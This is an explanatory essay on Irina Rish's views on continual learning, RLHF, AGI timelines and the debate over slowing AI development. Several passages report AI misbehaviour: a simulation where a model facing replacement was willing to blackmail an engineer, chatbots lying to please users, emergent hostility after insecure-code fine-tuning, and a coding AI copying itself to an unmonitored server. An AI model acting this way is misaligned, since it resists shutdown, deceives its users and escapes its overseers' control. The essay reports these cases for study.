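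Across 13 benchmarks, the updated 10-billion-parameter model averaged 47.7% and the retrained one 48.0%. The one worrying result was on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%. The updated model scored 28.8% and the retrained one 37.8%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too little data for the exam to be informative. They also pointed to a later team that used the same techniques and saw its MMLU score improve, which is reassuring but doesn't explain the gap.

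These experiments also directly test whether scale solves forgetting. Without replay, loss on the old data rose by 0.27 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one. The larger model, about 24 times the size, therefore forgot about 15% less, but its loss rose slightly more as a share of its starting value (13% against 12%). Two sizes can't establish a trend, but if a power law ran through these two points, halving the forgetting would take a model close to a million times larger. Replaying 5% of the old data removed about four fifths of the forgetting at both sizes.

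Some of the forgetting came from raising the learning rate rather than from new data. When Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate and continued training on the Pile, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.1 at its worst, compared with 0.35 when they switched to SlimPajama. They therefore tried a schedule that avoids raising the rate again. It holds the rate at a constant middle value and lowers it only to produce a finished model. The next update starts from a snapshot saved before the rate was lowered. This worked as well as the usual schedule, but only on the small model and with new data of the same kind as the old.

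Companies have used similar methods at much larger scale. DeepSeek continued training its DeepSeek-V2 model on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay, and the model became much better at programming while keeping most of its general language ability. DeepSeek could replay its own old data, but outsiders who want to update an open model often don't have the original data, which is an obstacle to Rish's plan of building on each other's work. Ibrahim and colleagues suggested using text generated by the model as a substitute, but left that for later.

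### Learning from experience

Continual pre-training happens before a model reaches its users. Engineers collect a large dataset, mix it, train on it and test the result. A deployed system that learned from its own experience would instead get its data one event at a time, in whatever order the events happened. Ibrahim and colleagues came slightly closer to this when they trained on SlimPajama one domain at a time, but the results were poor enough that they recommended mixing the domains.

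Richard Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* Rish likes to quote, thinks this second kind of learning is the one that matters. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to work on it. In a 2026 episode of the podcast Training Data, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton complained that a language model's weights never change while people use it. He considers language models both a good and a bad example of his lesson, because they use enormous amounts of compute but depend on a finite supply of human writing.

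Sutton and Javed base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world contains many other minds, so it is far more complex than any single mind. A system's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Rish's argument about hitting the wall is similar, but she allowed that scale could handle a fixed set of tasks.

Javed accepted that some products already learn continually in a limited way. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, updates its autocomplete model on batches of data from many users. Training on batches protects the model, because updating all its weights on a single example can damage what it learned earlier. But this method doesn't let one person teach their own copy something specific.

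Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In his solution, the system learns a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. He combines this with continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps adding new units with random weights during training. Both ideas resemble biological mechanisms that Rish discussed in 2021, in which connections become less plastic once they matter and new neurons grow. The third mechanism she discussed, fast and slow memory systems, inspired replay.

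In the two-weight model, step sizes alone can't be enough, because a tiny step size on w₁ would protect task A by preventing the model from learning task B. The method also needs spare weights, and continual backprop is one way to supply them. But the 2024 *Nature* paper on continual backprop mainly addressed a different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton hopes to have a far better form of continual deep learning within a couple of years. Javed added that nobody could simply apply these methods to an existing model, because it would have to learn its step sizes from the beginning. The claim that forgetting is curable is reasonable but still unproven.

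Rish has been moving in a similar direction. Her 2025 Foresight talk covered brain-inspired dynamical systems and more efficient approaches, and by then she had co-founded a start-up and released a set of open compressed models. Compressed models need less storage and computing power, which helps people without a data centre. In the 2024 keynote she had also raised the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's idea that intelligence may develop because a body has to keep itself in balance or die. Today's networks have no comparable need. Her 2026 Foresight talk was titled *Beyond Scaling: Toward Continual and Adaptive Intelligence*, and the website of the CERC in Autonomous AI Lab now describes her aim as "reliable, continually learning AI". She still works on scale, and the same website lists both research on how models change with size and further awards of government compute.

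People disagree about how much this matters for AGI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that it is hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of language models because they lack some basic capabilities, continual learning above all. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with him, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more optimistic.

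The case for present methods is that a model can read hundreds of pages at once and keep notes on anything longer. Patel replied in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) with the analogy of a beginner who tries to play the saxophone and writes notes for the next beginner, who does the same. However many students take a turn, none of them learns to play. The analogy works for skills that are hard to put into words, and the saxophone is close to the most favourable example he could have picked. But much office work consists of facts and procedures that people do write down for their successors. Models with fixed weights have also improved a great deal since 2025, so the lack of continual learning hasn't held up progress in general, even if it still keeps models from doing some jobs.

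The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that what's missing is a way to move knowledge from a model's temporary memory, the text it is reading, into its permanent memory, its weights. Stephanie Chan presented new experiments on connecting the two at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* hypothesizes that a model that can identify its current task from context can limit its weight changes to those the task needs. In the two-weight example, the model would identify B as a new task before overwriting w₁.

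Chan also warned that widely deployed agents of this kind would be hard to evaluate and align, because many current techniques assume a single, unchanging model. A developer could test an agent thoroughly before release and still know little about how it would behave after a month of learning from its users.

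## AGI timelines, existential risk and the case against slowing down

Trazzi asked Rish whether truly general AI would arrive in her lifetime and how likely she thought an existential catastrophe was. His show notes list those questions without her answers, and she gave neither a date nor a percentage in her December 2023 talk or her 2024 keynote. Earlier in 2022, Caballero told The Inside View that his median date for AGI was 2040, with a 10% chance by about 2035. Two forecasters have since given earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast that his median was 2029. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave 2031 for the automation of AI research.

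Such dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, came on The Inside View in 2022 to discuss her survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. She asked some of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when AI could do every occupation. Grace considers the two questions quite similar, but the second group gave much later dates. Rish's AGI has to learn a wide range of tasks but need not be the best at any of them, so it could plausibly arrive before either milestone.

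Trazzi also asked Rish for the least impressive thing that AI would not do within five years, by October 2027. The question is hard because a spectacular feat is a safe answer but unlikely to be the least impressive one, and AI may soon achieve something more modest.

### Augmented intelligence

On another podcast two months after the interview, Rish said she wanted people to see AI as a tool for augmenting human abilities instead of something to control and regulate, according to the summary of the episode, *Prof. IRINA RISH*. She thought a hybrid of human and machine intelligence was a better goal than an AI smarter than humans. Her example was technology that tracks a person's mental states and helps them understand themselves. The episode's references include *The Extended Mind*, in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of the mind of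 someone who relies on it.

If the AI is part of a person, its goals can be that person's goals, which makes alignment look easier. But the partnership is stable only while the person contributes something. In chess, a person working with a program could beat programs alone for some years, until the programs got so good that the person mostly added mistakes.

Grace raised the different problem of who gets the thinking that AI makes possible. Through most of history, each person has had one brain's worth of thinking to use, so nobody's share was enormous. She expects AI to release a "fire hose" of new cognitive labour, much of which could go to one person or company, or to artificial minds with their own goals. Rish's work on open models partly addresses the concentration of AI in a few companies, but it does little about artificial minds with their own goals, so she still needs alignment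 to succeed.

### AI parenting

Rish's 2024 keynote has an example of what the episode's "AI parenting" might involve. Someone asked an older image-and-text model whether to help an elderly woman cross the road, and the model answered that she was a burden to society. Rish proposed giving it human feedback to "teach it some values".

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices:

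P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The formula predicts that people will prefer A to B 73% of the time if A scores one point higher, and 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. Training then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. Rish wondered whether larger models need fewer reminders and examples of how to behave, as one might hope of an older child. She called this the sample complexity of alignment and considered it an open question.

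This method rewards whatever the raters approve of, which isn't always what is true or good for them. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who founded Mila, told Silicon Valley Girl (2026) that chatbots lie to please him. To get honest criticism, he tells them his ideas are someone else's. Children also flatter their parents, but parents have other ways to find out what a child is like.

A deeper objection is that children inherit dispositions such as attachment, empathy and a desire for approval from the same evolutionary history as their parents, so parents only have to shape these dispositions, not create them. A neural network starts from random numbers. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed the worry that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and that the systems may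 have alien drives as a result.

The reply is that a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before anyone gives it feedback, so it has already absorbed much of human culture, including our moral ideas. I find this convincing as an account of where a model gets its knowledge of human values, but that knowledge doesn't ensure that those values guide its behavior.

Bengio said a model can also learn the wrong things by imitating people. People don't want to die, so a model that imitates them may learn to avoid being shut down. He described a simulation in which a model found planted files about its replacement, along with fake emails showing that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model was willing to blackmail the engineer, although nobody had asked it to. Bengio gave another possible explanation that doesn't involve imitation. Later training makes models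 better at planning, and a model with a mission can work out that it has to keep running to complete it. He said researchers don't know which of the two explains the behaviour.

An experiment from early 2025 gives the parenting analogy some support. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time. A model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, almost never gave such answers. So the first model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would hide security holes, much as a child might learn different things from the same act in different circumstances, although one bad habit rarely makes a child hostile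 to humanity.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, gave a talk in December 2025 on how human-like an AI needs to be. In the essay behind it, he argues that an AI with alien motivations could still be safe if it follows instructions in the situations that matter. If so, developers need less from an AI than parents need from a child, because the AI has to behave reliably but doesn't have to share their values. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who also favours acceleration, goes further than Rish's phrase. A chapter of Shapira's *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira* is titled "Alignment Is Just Good Parenting". The claim that good parenting is enough is hard to defend after the blackmail simulation.

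### Whose values?

Rish said that whenever she tells a class that alignment means alignment with human values, a student asks whose values. Her answer drew on Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who tried in *On What Matters* to reconcile three approaches to ethics. One judges actions by rules everyone could will, another by principles nobody could reasonably reject, and the third by rules with the best consequences. Parfit compared their defenders to climbers on different sides of the same mountain.

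To Rish, this looked like invariant risk minimisation, the technique her lab had used on the problem of cows on beaches. Suppose grass in the background correctly identifies cows 95% of the time in one set of photographs and 85% in another set of equal size, while the animal's shape is right 87% of the time in both. An ordinary network trained on all the photographs would favour grass, which is right 90% of the time on average, whereas invariant risk minimisation would favour shape, because its relation to the answer is the same in both sets. In Rish's comparison, the ethical traditions correspond to the sets of photographs, and Parfit was looking for the moral features common to all of them.

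The comparison is incomplete because the method relies on photographs already labelled correctly as cow or not cow. It uses those labels to decide which features to keep, but ethical traditions disagree about the correct answers. A search for common ground might also find only principles that hardly anyone disputes, such as a ban on torture for fun, which wouldn't help a model with a question about abortion or euthanasia. Rish admitted that the problem might not be solvable but thought people should try anyway.

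Rish credited scale with most of the progress on the cow problem, which suggests another approach. A model that has read moral arguments from many cultures may likewise describe human disagreement very well, but somebody still has to decide what it should do when people disagree.

### Caution without fear

Rish illustrates her case against slowing down with a science fiction story, Marc Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction*. Its main character travels the galaxy in her mind and learns what happened to civilisations that reached the singularity, the point where technology transforms them. Some moved too fast and carelessly, and ended badly. In others, frightened governments stifled progress and the civilisation slowly died out. The survivors went ahead with "caution, without fear". In December 2023, Rish called the story her blueprint, described herself as a techno-optimist and said that researchers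 should develop safety and capabilities together.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio signed it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* that such a delay "smacks of" obscurantism. Rish recalled that when calls to stop AI development seemed likely to affect government decisions, several researchers responded by forming the AI Optimism community, in which she took part. Its founders and most active members were Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the open-model group EleutherAI, and Quintin Pope.

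The community wanted people to be able to use and contribute to AI without overly strict regulation. Rish said that stopping progress might be as dangerous as the outcomes people feared. The story makes this sound more obvious than it is, because a civilisation that permanently stifles progress is very different from one that pauses it for six months.

About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose AGI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Belrose and Pope put the total risk at about 1%, so the delay would have to remove three quarters of it. Grace put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 7%, so removing a ninth would be enough. The case for delay is stronger if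 future generations count, because extinction would then be much worse, or if AGI would prevent fewer deaths. Rish's position therefore depends on either the risk being low or there being a good reason to think that extra time would do little to reduce it.

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Belrose and Pope argued that the risk is low, partly because AIs are "white boxes": developers can inspect and change every weight in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* accepts that having the weights is a reason for hope, but objects that it is very far from understanding them and that interpretability research has been slow to close the gap.

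Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, put the risk much higher than 1%. Byrnes argued that somebody might fail to use even an easy technical solution, and doubted that arguments about language models would apply to powerful AI trained in a different way. This doubt is a particular problem for Rish, who wants to move beyond today's transformers to brain-inspired systems. If she succeeds, some of the evidence for her optimism will no longer apply.

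### Is it a race?

A common argument against slowing down is that a less careful rival would take the lead. Grace questioned whether AI development is an arms race at all. In the usual model of an arms race, each side does better by building more weapons whatever the other does, but this isn't true if the winner gets killed too.

An example with invented payoffs illustrates the difference. Two countries can each race to build AGI or hold back, and the numbers are the first country's payoffs.

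| First country | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, no risk of catastrophe | 3 | 1 |
| Races, no risk of catastrophe | 5 | 2 |
| Holds back, 7% risk if anyone races | 3 | −6.07 |
| Races, 7% risk if anyone races | −2.35 | −5.14 |

Without the risk, a country does better to race whatever its rival does. The last two rows add a 7% chance, whenever anybody races, of a catastrophe worth −100 to everyone. A country now does better to hold back if its rival does, but it should still race if its rival races. It is therefore stable for both to race or for both to hold back, and which occurs depends on whether each side can trust or check the other. With these payoffs, holding back becomes the better response to a rival who holds back once the risk reaches just under 2%. At the 1% that Belrose and Pope estimated, a country would still want to race against such a rival.

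Grace said that racing is sometimes the better choice in more complicated models, though often it isn't. Her 7% was also lower than the estimates of some people in AI safety, and her main source of optimism was that those people might be wrong about how bad things are. Many researchers working on capabilities were concerned too, giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance in her survey, which about 15% of those invited answered. The share of respondents who rated alignment among the most important problems in the field rose from 5% in the earlier survey to 20%.

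Rish would find it harder to attribute Bengio's change of mind to excessive fear of technology, because he had spent decades making AI more capable. In 2023 he concluded that machines had learned to manipulate language about as well as people, which he described as Alan Turing's threshold for machines that could overtake us. This had happened much earlier than people expected, and nobody understood what was going on inside the networks. He worried about his children and his one-year-old grandson, then redirected his research to the risks. Rish had been persuaded to work on scaling by GPT-3 three years earlier. The two worked at the same institute and both took the progress seriously, but they disagreed about whether the ability to control AI would keep up with it.

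Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University and Mila, wasn't very worried either, but his reason conflicted with Rish's. He told Trazzi in 2022 that AGI isn't a coherent concept, because no learning algorithm can be best at every possible task. An AI that writes excellent AI code might produce a successor that is better at code and nothing else, so he didn't expect runaway improvement. For the same reason, he doubted that such an AI would be good at manipulating people who tried to control it. He also disagreed with Rish about DeepMind's Gato results, which he took to show that training on related tasks still helped more than training on everything.

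But a coding system wouldn't necessarily need to manipulate anyone if it could break into a poorly monitored server and copy itself there. The model in the blackmail simulation planned and also understood what would embarrass an engineer, the kind of combination Richards thought unlikely. He said he would reconsider if people could no longer find silly behaviour in larger models, however hard they looked. That test is demanding because a system can be dangerous and still make silly mistakes.

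### Can an idle network act on its own?

Rish thought current models were less worrying because they are idle between inputs. In 2023 she said that networks without the constant activity found even in larval zebrafish are "much less capable of doing things on their own", adding that this was just an opinion.

Today's agents get around the limitation by running the model in a loop. A program sends the model a goal, the model outputs an action such as running code, and the program carries it out and sends back the result as input. The model can also save notes for later. The network is still idle between calls, as Rish described, but the system can keep working for as long as the program runs.

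The non-profit METR measures the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In early 2026, Bengio quoted a doubling time of seven months for this measure. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours. These are mostly software tasks, and a model may take far less time to do 27 hours of human work. Still, lack of internal activity has clearly not stopped models from pursuing a goal through many steps.

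Rish's opinion is more plausible when it comes to starting a task, since somebody has to launch the loop and give the agent a goal. But this is only limited reassurance, because people launch agents all the time, and in Bengio's second explanation the unwanted goals appear only after a person has assigned a harmless one. Her own research could also remove whatever protection idleness provides, since she suggested in 2024 that constant activity might improve a network's agency.

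### Alignment work at Mila

The interview has a chapter on alignment research at Mila, some of which grew out of the interest in scaling in 2022. Caballero, who called himself a "beneficial AGI researcher", borrowed Anthropic's definition of an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless. Rish later said that the broken scaling law also fitted alignment measurements from Anthropic's papers. Her lab went on to appoint Julia Bossmann as alignment coordinator, and one of its students, Alexis Roger, studied how to evaluate and improve the ethics of models that handle both images and text.

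Rish also invited opponents to speak. Her list of panelists for her December 2023 scaling workshop included Belrose, LeCun, Bengio and Max Tegmark, the president of the institute behind the pause letter. Some researchers at Mila objected to campaigns about extinction because the campaigns might obscure the harm AI was already doing, so opinion there didn't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists.

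The website of the CERC in Autonomous AI Lab now lists robustness and interpretability among Rish's subjects, and Mila describes her as studying both capabilities and alignment in foundation models. She called for this combined research in 2023. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely, and that researchers could already work on many of the underlying problems. He thought the bigger difficulty was implementing safety work amid a frontier company's competing demands. His view supports Rish's claim that capabilities and alignment research can go together, but also suggests safety may lose out when the two compete.

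Bengio took a different route and in June 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit that develops what he calls "scientist AI". According to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), he wants to train a system to make honest predictions without favouring any outcome, somewhat like a scientific law. Such a system could act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, the system would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

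Bengio and Rish both link danger to a system's capacity to act on its own. He wants to build a powerful system without that capacity, while she hopes to build autonomous systems that are also reliable. His guardrail could fail if its predictor is inaccurate in situations unlike its training data, or if a capable agent finds harmful actions that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. Bengio had still become more optimistic by early 2026, because he saw a way to ensure an AI has no hidden bad intentions.

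### The dispute over pace in 2026

Both sides now call themselves pro-human. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, announced a declaration of principles in March by faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations, amid what the Future of Life Institute called a backlash to Silicon Valley overreach. The Alliance for the Future, which favours faster development, sets out its own "pro-human vision" in *The Case for Human Centered Acceleration*. That vision starts from confidence that people can build and guide powerful technology, which is close to what Rish said in 2024.

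Some of the people most worried about AI still see potential benefits in it and object to certain kinds of pause. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence could bring great abundance if people could steer it. Kokotajlo called a last-minute pause by developers acting alone a "terrifying path", even though the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* depends on one. He wants a more systematic solution in place beforehand.

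Any such solution has to limit something, and compute is the obvious candidate because large data centres are easier to monitor than ideas. Kaplan's December 2026 figures make an effective limit harder to set. If models trained with less than 10^26 operations can advance the frontier, a cap on the size of training runs would miss some of the systems it was meant to slow down, and it would miss more each year as algorithms improved. A cap on total research compute might work better, since researchers also need compute to find those algorithms, but it would restrict much more than the few largest training runs. Rish's objection to overly strict regulation would then be stronger, because academic and open-source groups depend on the same machines.
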